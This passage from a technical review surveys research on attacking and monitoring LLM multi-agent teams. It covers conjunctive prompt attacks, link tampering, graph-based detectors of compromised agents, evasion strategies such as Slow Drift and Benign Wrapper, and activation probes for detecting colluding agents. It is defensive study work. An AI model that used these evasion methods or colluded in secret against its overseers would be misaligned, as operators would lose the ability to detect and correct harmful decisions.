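These costs are modest, but the tests used only one framework, Magentic-One, and one model, GPT-4o.

### When two harmless parts meet

TOMA sends a complete harmful instruction through the team. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack split into two parts that each look harmless alone. One part, called the key, is a short piece of text in a user's request. The other is hidden in one agent's template, the fixed text that surrounds every request to its model. An attacker could conceivably tamper with the template if the operator gets that agent from an outside supplier and cannot inspect it.

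Suppose Lead divides a request among the reviewers, and someone has tampered with Security's template. If the part with the key goes to Logic, nothing happens, because Logic's template is clean. If Security receives a part without the key, it is meant to behave normally. The harmful behaviour requires both:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{key reaches the agent}) \times P(\text{template takes effect} \mid \text{key arrives})$$

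If the key reaches Security 60% of the time and the template then takes effect 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in 48% of cases. A filter that checks the request and the template separately may find nothing wrong with either, because the danger depends on where Lead sends the request.

Arif and colleagues tested this with a simulated dispatcher that sent account-related requests to the tampered agent with a fixed probability. A parameter $\rho$ (unrelated to MIRAGE's $\rho$) raised that probability if the request contained the key. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate was 22% at $\rho = 0$, 51% at 0.4 and 73% at 0.8. It was 2% to 5% when only one of the two parts was present.

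Much of this increase follows from the set-up, since a higher $\rho$ by definition means that the key arrives more often. Arif and colleagues say that the attacker does not control the dispatcher and that $\rho$ represents how strongly real dispatchers react to wording, but their experiments do not measure that reaction in any deployed system.

The comparison covers three topologies. In the star, the client agent sends each part of the request directly to another agent. In the chain, the parts pass through a line of agents. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has one-way links and no loops. A star or chain with one-way links is a simple DAG, but a DAG can also have branches that meet again. The table combines results for three small open models and the three values of $\rho$.

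| Topology | Lowest success rate | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Chain | 15% | 52% | 73% |
| DAG | 19% | 57% | 76% |

The averages differ far less between topologies than between values of $\rho$. Before the attackers optimised where they put the two parts, no topology was consistently the weakest. The DAG was the most vulnerable with Gemma 2B, at 40%, but the least vulnerable with Mistral 7B, at 10%. Optimisation raised the average over all topologies from 23–33%, depending on the model, to 60–65%.

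The template, one of the attack's two parts, sometimes took effect without the key. Arif and colleagues describe the rate of such activations as near zero, but in some of their results for the optimised attack it was as high as half of cases. An operator who tested that agent with ordinary requests would have a good chance of noticing.

Guard models that inspect individual messages detected many of the simpler attacks but far fewer of the optimised ones. Restricting agents to approved tools only lowered the attack success rate from 73% to 62%, and showing each agent just the text it needed only lowered it to 58%.

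But an attack counted as successful if the agent's output contained a particular marker word. Restricting an agent's tools could stop it from deleting a file, but not from writing a word. The 62% may therefore understate how well such a restriction would prevent actual damage.

### Tampering with a link

An attacker on a link between agents can change the messages they exchange without altering the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* represents each agent by the set of agents it can receive messages from and the set it can send messages to. Each agent first receives messages, then responds.

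How much an attacker gains from one link depends on the size of these sets. In the star, Security hears only from Lead, so an attacker who controls the link from Lead to Security controls everything Security learns from the team. In the complete graph, the attacker would need to control four links to do the same. If the attacker controlled only one, Security could compare the altered message with three genuine ones.

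Huang and colleagues found with AutoInject that even unplanned errors in one agent's messages can do a lot of damage. An attacker who reads the conversation and chooses what to change might do more damage with fewer changes.

Liang and colleagues consider intercepting messages and impersonating agents seldom feasible in practice, so TOMA does neither. Their objection is stronger for agents that run inside one company's software than for agents from several firms that communicate over a network.

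Message authentication is the standard protection against tampering on a link. The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the receiver checks that the code and the message match. If an attacker changes Security's "reject" to "no objection" on the way to Lead, the check fails. It also fails if the attacker writes a new message in Security's name without Security's key.

The protection has to cover the whole route. If Lead summarises the other reviewers' opinions and authenticates only its own summary, Logic can verify that the summary came from Lead but not that Security agreed with it. A compromised Lead could therefore misreport the other reviewers' opinions. Anyone can check a digital signature using the signer's public key, so Lead could forward Security's signed original and Logic could verify it directly.

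| Threat | What authentication does |
|---|---|
| A changed message on a link | Detects it, if the receiver checks |
| A message in another agent's name | Detects it, unless the attacker has that agent's secret key |
| An old message sent again | Detects it only if the protected text includes a number or time |
| A withheld message | Cannot prevent it; numbering can reveal a gap |
| A false claim by a compromised agent | Confirms the sender, but not the claim |
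| A hostile web page that honest agents pass on | Nothing, because every message is authentic |
| A tampered template that reacts to a key | Nothing, because both parts arrive unchanged |

The last three threats include TOMA and the conjunctive attacks, which exploit messages sent by the agents named as their senders. Agents may also fail to check signatures, as apparently happened on OpenAI's July message board.

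Signatures can make topology inference easier. WebWeaver guesses who wrote a message from its style, which is unnecessary when a signature names the sender. If agents forward signed messages as evidence, a compromised agent that receives them can learn who has been writing to whom. Encryption hides messages from an outsider monitoring the link, but not from a compromised agent that is supposed to receive them.

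## Can a monitor find the compromised agent from the message graph?

Signatures cannot stop a compromised agent from lying under its own name, so a monitor has to judge what the agents write. One family of monitors compares each agent's messages with its neighbors' messages, then cuts the links of any agent that stands out. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design that the later monitors modify.

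### One agent through one round

After each round, G-Safeguard converts the conversation into numbers. A text-embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each node holds an embedding of what that agent has written so far, and each edge holds an embedding of the messages sent along it. A graph neural network (GNN) then updates the description of every agent using its neighbours:

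$$h_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(h_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(h_j^{(l-1)}, e_{ji}) : j \text{ writes to } i\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the network's description of agent $i$ after $l$ layers, and $e_{ji}$ is the embedding of the messages from $j$ to $i$. The function $\psi$ combines a neighbour's description with its messages, AGGR pools the results from all neighbours, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own description. After the last layer, a classifier computes the probability that the agent is under attack, $p_i = \sigma(f(h_i^{(L)}))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

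Suppose the five reviewers form a complete graph and an attacker controls Speed. To keep the arithmetic short, let one number stand in for each embedding, measuring how strongly the agent insists that the password-reset page is safe. Speed has 0.9, Lead 0.2, Logic 0.1, Testing 0.3 and Security 0.2. Let a single layer subtract the neighbours' average from the agent's own number, and let the classifier be $\sigma(10h - 3)$. For Speed, $h = 0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so $p = \sigma(4) \approx 0.98$. Testing is the most suspicious honest agent, with $h = 0.3 - 0.35 = -0.05$ and $p \approx 0.03$. (The real network learns its functions from examples.)

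G-Safeguard now removes Speed's four outgoing links, a step called edge pruning. Speed can still read the other agents' messages, but they receive nothing from Speed in the next round.

How much pruning an agent disrupts the team depends on the agent's position. In the complete graph, the other four reviewers can still exchange messages. In the star, pruning Lead would leave them without any messages. This would stop the attack if the alarm was correct, but it would end the discussion either way. A pruned suspect can also still vote unless the operator removes its vote separately.

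### What pruning achieved in attacked teams

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled. They tested it on five models, in chains, trees, stars and random graphs, against three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an agent has instructions to argue for a wrong answer. In a tool attack, it passes on an instruction hidden in a tool's output. In a memory attack, its memory contains false material. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for prompt injection on CSQA, a set of common-sense questions. The ASR is the share of agents that respond wrongly or harmfully.

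| Team | Opening replies | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, chain | 29% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, star | 29% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini, random | 29% | 54% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3, chain | 24% | 55% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3, star | 25% | 74% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3, random | 24% | 76% | 32% |

The ASR is already well above zero in the opening replies, because agents make mistakes on their own. Cutting links does not correct those mistakes, so at best pruning can be expected to keep the ASR near its opening value. By that standard, G-Safeguard stopped nearly all of the spread in these teams. Over all five models and four topologies, it lowered the ASR on these questions by about 21 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of over 40% matches only the best cases, which used DeepSeek-V3.

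G-Safeguard's results were much less consistent against tool attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 26–48% to 3–4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ASR was higher with the defence in all four topologies, averaging 27% compared with 20% without it. The detector was trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations and may have misjudged Claude's, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

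The detector, trained on teams of eight agents, transferred to larger teams without retraining. It lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 12% in a team of 65 and from 23% to 2% in a team of 80.

### Training without examples of attacks

Operators rarely have labelled attacks to train a detector on, and the next attacker may do something new. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when it was trained on memory attacks.

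Their own detector, BlindGuard, learns only from harmless conversations. It describes each agent by three embeddings joined together: the agent's own response, the average of its neighbours' responses, and the average of the whole team's. To give the detector something to tell apart from normal agents, Miao and colleagues make artificial attackers by adding noise to some of the embeddings:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \alpha\,\lVert x_i\rVert\,\frac{\epsilon_i}{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert}$$

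The noise points in a random direction $\epsilon_i$ and is $\alpha$ times as long as the original embedding. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so their setting of $\alpha = 0.8$ turns the embedding by about 39 degrees. Training then pulls the descriptions of normal agents together and pushes the artificial attackers away. In use, an agent's suspicion score is its average similarity to the team, with the sign reversed:

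$$s_i = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

In the memory-attack test, BlindGuard had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, which means it would rate an honest agent as more suspicious than an attacker in about one comparison in four. It was still clearly better than G-Safeguard at recognising this attack, which neither had trained on.

The score is also reliable only when attackers are in the minority. Suppose three of the five reviewers are compromised. If similarity is 1 within the compromised and honest groups and 0 between them, the compromised agents score −0.6 and the honest ones −0.4, so the honest agents look more suspicious. A single compromised agent can produce the same result by persuading two others.

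Miao and colleagues tried two ways of evading BlindGuard. In one, the attackers imitated the reasoning behind the correct answer while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.84, about the same as against the ordinary attack. In the other, a compromised agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from its accomplices. BlindGuard again limited the spread, but the test was easier than it sounds because BlindGuard was set to isolate three agents and exactly three were compromised. It could therefore isolate the decoy and still isolate both accomplices.

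### Evidence from single words

An embedding of a whole message can hide a short instruction inside a long, ordinary review. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore score each message at two levels, once as a whole and once token by token. Their detector, XG-Guard, averages all the agents' descriptions to estimate the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each message and each token lies from it. It combines the two standardised scores as

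$$s = \hat{s}^{\text{message}} + \text{Cov}(\hat{s}^{\text{message}}, \hat{s}^{\text{token}})\;\hat{s}^{\text{token}}$$

The covariance is positive when the two levels tend to rank agents alike. If they rank agents in opposite orders, it is negative and reverses the token score.

This weighting was essential. In star topologies under tool attacks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.99 with both levels and 0.91 with the message level alone. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two scores instead, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An operator can also use the token scores to see which words triggered the alarm. In one case these included "find the personal details", although the detector sometimes highlighted punctuation too. An agent's token score is an average over its whole message, so a few hostile words count for less in a longer message.

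Results from different papers in this family are not comparable, even when the set-ups sound identical. For GPT-4o-mini agents in random graphs under prompt injection on CSQA, the undefended ASR was 54% in Wang and colleagues' tests, 42% in Miao and colleagues' and 38% in Pan and colleagues'. But Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors under the same conditions, and the table below averages their results over four topologies. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the ASR after three rounds.

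| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense (CSQA) | 40.2% | 1.00, 18.8% | 0.78, 24.3% | 0.90, 22.5% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge (MMLU) | 36.8% | 0.99, 18.2% | 0.83, 21.7% | 0.93, 20.6% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics (GSM8K) | 15.4% | 0.99, 7.9% | 0.67, 12.3% | 0.98, 10.1% |
| Tool attack (InjecAgent) | 41.4% | 0.99, 7.2% | 0.86, 15.0% | 0.99, 7.3% |
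| Memory attack (PoisonRAG) | 22.3% | 0.99, 4.5% | 0.81, 11.4% | 0.99, 4.3% |
| Memory attack (CSQA) | 25.1% | 0.96, 5.4% | 0.74, 14.4% | 0.94, 2.1% |

G-Safeguard had the advantage of labelled attacks. XG-Guard came close to it without them and ranked agents better than BlindGuard in every row.

### Always three suspects

In these comparisons, exactly three agents were compromised, and the detectors that Miao and Pan and their colleagues built always isolated the three agents with the highest scores. Miao and colleagues chose this rule because some older methods would otherwise flag nearly every agent and shut down all communication. But the rule relies on knowing how many agents are compromised, which a real operator can't know. It would isolate at least two honest agents if there were only one attacker, and three if there were none.

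The rule also makes a lower ASR weak evidence that a monitor found the attackers, because isolating any three agents leaves fewer links for a false claim to travel along. Pan and colleagues tested DOMINANT, an older method for finding anomalies in any kind of graph. On prompt injection with CSQA, its AUROC averaged 0.45, slightly worse than chance, but it still reduced the ASR from 40% to 32%, about two-fifths of the reduction that G-Safeguard achieved. Isolating the wrong agents can also raise the ASR. Under memory attacks on the same questions, DOMINANT's AUROC was 0.30 and the ASR rose from 25% to 45%.

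Miao and colleagues also tried BlindGuard with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of suspects vary. In five of eight combinations of attack and topology, the ASR was about the same as or slightly lower than with the rule of three. In the other three combinations it was clearly higher, for example 15% instead of 9% under memory attacks in random graphs. They did not report how many honest agents the threshold flagged.

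### Separating attackers from the agents they misled

If Speed persuades Logic that the page is safe and the monitor then cuts Speed's links, Logic still repeats the claim. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call an agent like Logic infected, meaning that no attacker controls it and its reply was right at first but is now wrong. In their tests, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 points higher under memory attacks and 30 points higher under tool attacks when the defense dealt with only the attackers than when it also dealt with infected agents.

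INFA-Guard gives every agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker ($P^{\text{atk}}$) and one of being infected ($P^{\text{inf}}$). To detect a change of mind, it looks at an agent's latest message, the difference from the message before, and the average so far. It also uses the topology. If agents catch false beliefs only from their neighbours, an infected agent must have a neighbour that is infected or an attacker. During training, each agent that breaks this rule adds a penalty:

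$$P_i^{\text{inf}}\,\big(1 - \max_j P_j^{\text{atk}}\big)^2\big(1 - \max_j P_j^{\text{inf}}\big)^2$$

The maxima are taken over agent $i$'s neighbours. In the star, Logic's only neighbour is Lead. If Logic's infection probability is 0.8, and Lead's attack and infection probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the penalty is $0.8 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.8^2 \approx 0.41$. If Lead's infection probability is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls below 0.01. In use, the program applies a similar rule to an isolated "infected" agent, either clearing it or accusing its most suspicious neighbour.

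Language models can also switch from a right answer to a wrong one without any bad influence. Such an agent is infected under Zhou and colleagues' definition, and the rule may then lead the program to flag an honest neighbour.

INFA-Guard replaces suspected attackers instead of cutting them off from the team. Each one is replaced with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, and a language model rewrites the replies of infected agents. This keeps the links intact, but the team can lose a specialist. For example, if INFA-Guard replaced Security with a copy of Logic, no agent would be looking for ways an intruder could get in.

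Zhou and colleagues compared their method with G-Safeguard and the Inspector, the message-correcting agent that worked well in Huang and colleagues' coding teams. The table shows the ASR after three rounds in random topologies, first with GPT-4o-mini agents and then with the much larger Qwen3-235B.

| Attack | No defence | Inspector | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 59.3%, 79.3% | 26.9%, 76.3% | 31.7%, 26.3% | 23.3%, 13.4% |
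| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 41.0%, 58.3% | 19.2%, 50.7% | 17.5%, 22.7% | 15.0%, 20.0% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 18.0%, 11.0% | 12.4%, 16.1% | 6.7%, 3.3% | 6.7%, 3.3% |
| Tool attack | 67.5%, 14.3% | 24.3%, 4.7% | 13.1%, 7.3% | 2.1%, 3.7% |
| Memory attack | 38.3%, 44.0% | 25.5%, 34.0% | 18.0%, 13.3% | 6.1%, 8.7% |

The 33% average reduction that Zhou and colleagues report for INFA-Guard is in percentage points and is relative to no defence. INFA-Guard's average advantage over G-Safeguard is about 6 points. The Inspector helped GPT-4o-mini teams but did little for Qwen3 teams under prompt injection, and it more than tripled the tokens read. INFA-Guard added about 7% to the tokens read and 9% to those written, while G-Safeguard added none because its GNN doesn't use a language model.

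Some of INFA-Guard's advantage may come from better answers rather than better detection. It uses GPT-4o to rewrite infected replies and prompts it to give the correct answer, so a team of GPT-4o-mini agents gets help from a stronger model. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-235B. INFA-Guard also needs labels for both attackers and infected agents, and it has to observe at least one round before it can act.

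*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method that also adapts the graph as the conversation proceeds, by evaluating each agent. Zhou and colleagues object that methods relying on a single score often confuse the agents an attacker has misled with the attacker itself.

### Messages that resemble harmless ones

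All these detectors rely on hostile messages having unusual embeddings. Hostile messages in the tests usually do, because the attackers argue insistently while honest agents write short, task-focused replies. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, argue that detection rates may therefore be high because the attacks have an obvious style, not because the defence is robust.

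They support this with a short theorem. Let a detector give each embedding $h$ a score $s(h)$ and accept the message if the score is at least 0. Suppose every harmless message scores at least $\gamma$, and the score changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between embeddings. A message at distance $d$ from the nearest harmless one then scores at least $\gamma - Ld$, so the detector accepts everything within

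$$d \le \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

If harmless messages score at least $\gamma = 2$ and the score changes by at most $L = 4$ per unit of embedding distance, any message within half a unit of a harmless one passes. Zhang and colleagues add that training on obvious attacks can produce a large $\gamma$ and so a wide zone of acceptance. But a large $\gamma$ does not guarantee a wide zone, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both $\gamma$ and $L$ by ten and leaves the zone unchanged. The theorem also does not establish that anyone can write an effective attack whose embedding falls inside the zone, which would have to be tested experimentally.

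Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks and report that they evade embedding-based detectors. Slow Drift moves from the right answer to the wrong one over several rounds, so no single message stands out. INFA-Guard, which compares a message with the previous one, would also detect little of this change. Benign Wrapper surrounds a short directive with a long harmless text. Token-level scoring is designed to catch such messages, but a token's embedding can also lie close to harmless ones. Chaos Seeding encourages the honest agents to disagree, which makes their messages vary enough that the attacker's no longer looks unusual.

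Zhang and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token as it writes, which the text alone does not contain. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty. It is 0.69 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.06 when they have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The method averages the highest entropies in a message and converts the result into a confidence score. The system then either withholds messages with low confidence or shows the score to the receiving agents and tells them to discount uncertain messages. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved robustness across several models, datasets and topologies.

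Confidence isn't the same as honesty, however. An honest reviewer facing a hard question may be uncertain, and withholding its message would remove a useful warning. An attacker's agent may be quite sure of itself, particularly if its instructions present the wrong answer as certain, as they do in Wang and colleagues' prompt-injection tests. The operator also needs the token probabilities, which an agent supplied by another firm could withhold or falsify. (Activation probes need even deeper access to the model.)

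Both kinds of signal fade as the conversation continues. Once honest agents repeat the false claim, their messages resemble the attacker's in content and confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened faster in denser topologies, so although extra links are useful for cross-checking, they leave a monitor less time to identify who introduced a false claim.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every agent after every round has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest agent in 5% of checks. Ten agents over five rounds make 50 checks, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

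$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

On average, a harmless run would produce 2.5 false alarms. If the monitor permanently cut off everyone it flagged, it would isolate between two and three of the ten agents by the end. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run at 5%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.1%.

Errors probably aren't independent, since an honest agent with an unusual role or style may look odd in every round. In the extreme case, the monitor makes the same mistakes in all five rounds, and the chance that a run contains a false alarm falls to $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. The average number of false alarms is still 2.5, but they concentrate on the same agents, which in a team of specialists may be the ones that have information the others lack.

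A monitor can isolate fewer innocent agents if it cuts an agent's links only after two alarms in a row. If its errors are independent, this lowers the chance of wrongly isolating at least one agent during the run from 92% to about 9%, but it hardly helps if the monitor keeps making the same mistake about the same agent. Waiting also gives an attacker an extra round, and the early rounds matter most. In Wang and colleagues' undefended DeepSeek-V3 star networks, the attack success rate on common-sense questions rose from 25% to 48% in the first round of discussion, to 66% in the second and to 74% in the third.

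The harm from wrongly flagging an honest agent depends on how the defense responds. T-Guard can restrict a suspected agent's permissions, and INFA-Guard rewrites a suspicious reply, so an honest agent may still be able to contribute. An operator could reserve pruning for high scores and require stronger evidence before cutting off a hub. None of the comparisons between G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and INFA-Guard reports how often these defenses would interrupt harmless runs, which an operator would need to know before choosing a threshold.

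### Finding ordinary faults

An agent can also stand out because it has made a mistake, like the tester in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* that wrote tests for an unrelated function. A monitor that looks for unusual messages might well mistake that tester for an attacker and isolate it, and the team would still have no useful tests.

That paper, from October 2026, uses the topology to locate ordinary failures. The topology helps because errors can pass between agents only along its links. Suppose the five reviewers form a one-way chain from Lead to Speed, and Testing's report is sound but Security's is wrong. Security receives messages only from Testing, so the fault probably began with Security or on the link from Testing. Speed's later errors may all be consequences of that fault.

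In a two-way star, any agent can influence any other within two steps, so after a few rounds the operator cannot rule out any agent from the topology alone. The operator also needs a record of what each agent wrote in each round. If Logic stated the error in its first reply, before reading any messages, it did not get the error from a teammate, though it may have picked it up from the code it was reviewing.

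## Can a monitor detect that agents are colluding?

The detectors in the previous section look for an agent whose messages differ from everyone else's, but colluding agents may all write messages that look harmless. In an example from *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026), four agents have to decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurance that there is no serious danger. Two of them, Ursula and Amara, have secret instructions to favour the vendor, and they privately agree to stress how hard the holes are to exploit. Ursula then tells the others that an attack works only under conditions that are hard to reproduce in practice.

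An honest engineer could have written the same message. It is evidence of collusion only when read with Amara's messages and both agents' votes. The monitor also has to look for a coalition without knowing its size or members. Finding one suspicious agent is not enough, because an agent that deceives alone isn't colluding.

### What different monitors can see

| Monitor | What it can use | What it can miss |
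|---|---|---|
| Text reader | Messages in the channels it has access to | Private agreements and coded signals |
| Measure of actions | Votes, prices, bids or choices of task | Plans that agents have not yet carried out |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers while an agent writes | Agents whose models the operator does not run |

Measures of action include coalition advantage, which an auditor can compute only for a known coalition, and synergy, which harmless teamwork can also produce.

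In a blackjack game by Rose and colleagues, one agent counts the cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, and the partner adjusts its bets. The pair invents a new code in each of 20 games. Claude models that read the public conversation could not tell these games from honest ones without examples of such codes. Given examples of another kind of collusion, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20. Rose and colleagues confirmed the collusion from the partner's bets, which reveal it to anyone who knows the cards. Their activation probes detected it almost perfectly without examples of the game.

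### From four scores to one

The game is part of NARCBench, Rose and colleagues' benchmark for collusion monitors. Its main part has 50 committee scenarios, each run once with collusion and once without. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients receives a liver, and two of its four members have secret instructions to favour the patient backed by a major donor. These two agree on their approach in a private channel, then all four discuss the case for three rounds and vote. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

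They then trained a probe to separate the colluders' activations from those of the honest agents in the same runs. The probe finds a direction $d$ in the space of activations along which the two groups differ most clearly. If $z_j$ is agent $j$'s standardised activations, its score is

$$s_j = z_j \cdot d$$

A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles those of the colluders in the training data.

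The monitor still has to turn four scores into one verdict on the group. Peak Suspicion takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest:

$$S = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

Suppose one committee has two colluders and another has an honest member with an unusual style.

| Committee | Scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
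|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 1.2, 1.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| One unusual honest agent | 1.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.80 |

Peak Suspicion ranks the honest committee as more suspicious than the colluding one. Deception Split ranks them correctly, but it assumes that exactly two agents collude.

Rose and colleagues tested three other ways to combine the evidence. The Asymmetry Probe feeds the Deception Split and the scores' average, range and variance into a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and trains a classifier on all their activations. Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

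For each of the four open-weight models tested, at least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committee scenarios. Without retraining, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack. No method was best in every case, which fits the theory, since no known test is the most powerful for every coalition size and signal strength. With GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, Activation Alignment reached 0.99 on blackjack, while Deception Split reached only 0.40.

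Results were weaker in six other settings, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news reports. The best method's AUROC there was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. As Mohsin and Rahman point out, these settings have at most 36 harmless runs, so a nominal 1% rate allows no false alarms. When Rose and colleagues enlarged the groups to eight agents, no method's AUROC exceeded 0.74.

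### Distance from normal agents

AcMAS, a detector by Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, learns only from harmless runs. It scales the activations of normal agents to length one and averages them to get a reference point $\mu$. An agent's divergence is one minus the cosine similarity between its activations $h_i$ and that reference:

$$\delta_i = 1 - \cos(h_i, \mu)$$

AcMAS flags agents with a divergence above 0.12, which means that their activations point more than about 28 degrees away from the average.

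AcMAS checks each agent separately, so it does not require agents to work in rounds. Its AUROC was 0.976 to 0.995 across five test sets, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 7%. When agents acted at irregular times, G-Safeguard's AUROC fell from above 0.90 to between 0.61 and 0.71, while AcMAS's hardly changed.

AcMAS then pulls a flagged agent's activations toward the reference instead of cutting the agent off. Teams completed 98% of their tasks with AcMAS, compared with 83% with G-Safeguard. But a task counted as complete if the team produced any final output, correct or not.

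Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS on agents compromised by injected prompts, manipulated tools or poisoned memories, so their results don't show that it can detect a coalition. Because AcMAS doesn't combine evidence across agents, it can only detect collusion that makes individual agents look abnormal.

### Agents that refuse to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting whether the agent decides to follow it.

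Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark to separate the two. It has 2,500 committee episodes, based on NARCBench's scenarios, and 1,476 episodes in which agents decide whether to accept a code change. (The 2,500 appears to exclude 700 ordinary control runs and 1,100 runs in which agents chose freely.) Three to eight agents, usually running on Qwen3-14B, discuss for four rounds and then vote.

The most important addition is a group of refusers, agents that receive the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they have decided not to take part. They then tell the others privately that they won't take part. Other episodes contain agents that compare notes privately for honest reasons, or that openly argue for the option the colluders want.

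This is a single paper from November 2026, and other researchers have had little time to replicate or challenge its results. Mohsin and Rahman registered several of their predictions in advance and released their code and data, which makes the results easier to check.

### When the vote reveals the answer

A collusive run counts as successful in the new benchmark if every colluder votes for the target option. NARCBench's committee part likewise includes only runs in which the colluders voted as instructed, and scores them after the vote. The data then include the vote's outcome, which a monitor can use to recognise collusion.

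Mohsin and Rahman tested a rule that flags an episode if any agent voted for the target. It detected successful collusion with an AUROC of 0.990 without using any messages or activations, but it detected nothing before the vote. Language models that judged the conversations had an AUROC of 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

A controlled test scores every collusion attempt, successful or not, before the outcome is known. This makes detection harder because the monitor can't use the outcome as evidence and because failed attempts may leave weaker traces. In the committee task, 588 of the 1,000 attempts failed. An operator who wants to prevent a bad decision needs the warning before the vote anyway.

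### Detecting the instruction

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own episodes using NARCBench's method. The probe could not separate colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46) and did poorly at separating colluders from honest agents that coordinated in private (AUROC 0.60).

They also reimplemented AcMAS, because its code was not public. Their version scored 0.93 at separating colluders from agents with no special instruction, but only 0.57 at separating colluders from refusers. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. It also flagged 19% of ordinary agents, far more than in Xu and colleagues' tests, so it may be a weaker detector than the original.

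The usual comparison, between colluders and ordinary agents, proves little. A baseline classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size scored 0.88 at separating those two groups, but only 0.54 at separating colluders from refusers.

A probe trained with refusers and other innocent agents as counterexamples separated colluders from refusers with a score of 1.00. It caught 86% of all collusion attempts before the vote, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

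Mohsin and Rahman then removed the secret instruction, the refusal note and the private messages from each agent's context, and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Similar tests gave AUROCs of 0.75 on code review, 0.80 with Mistral Small 24B and 0.77 with Qwen3-32B.

The collusive instruction alone cannot explain this drop, because colluders and refusers both received it. The refusal note is the more likely source, as Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge, although the private messages were also removed. A probe may also perform worse on messages processed without the context in which the agent wrote them, because its training included no such cases.

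A comparison that leaves the context intact supports the main conclusion. Some colluders received the instruction but did not make a private deal or vote for the target. The refuser-trained probe still flagged 59% of episodes with these colluders. It flagged 90% of episodes when the colluders acted on the instruction and 5% when agents had the refusal note.

An alarm about an instruction can still be useful, because an operator would want to know that an attacker had slipped a secret instruction into an agent's input even if the agent refused it. An operator who can read the prompts could check for this more directly than with a probe, although a simple word-based classifier that read the agents' prompts and private messages caught only 49% of attempts. But an operator who isolates every flagged agent would also isolate the ones that refused, which could have reported the plot.

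A test of what a monitor responds to therefore needs agents that were told to collude and declined, agents that received the same prompt but made different choices, and runs with the instruction removed.

### Collusion that never appears in public

In these tests, activation probes appear to detect collusion much better than monitors that read text, but part of the difference comes from what the text contains. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of successful attempts.

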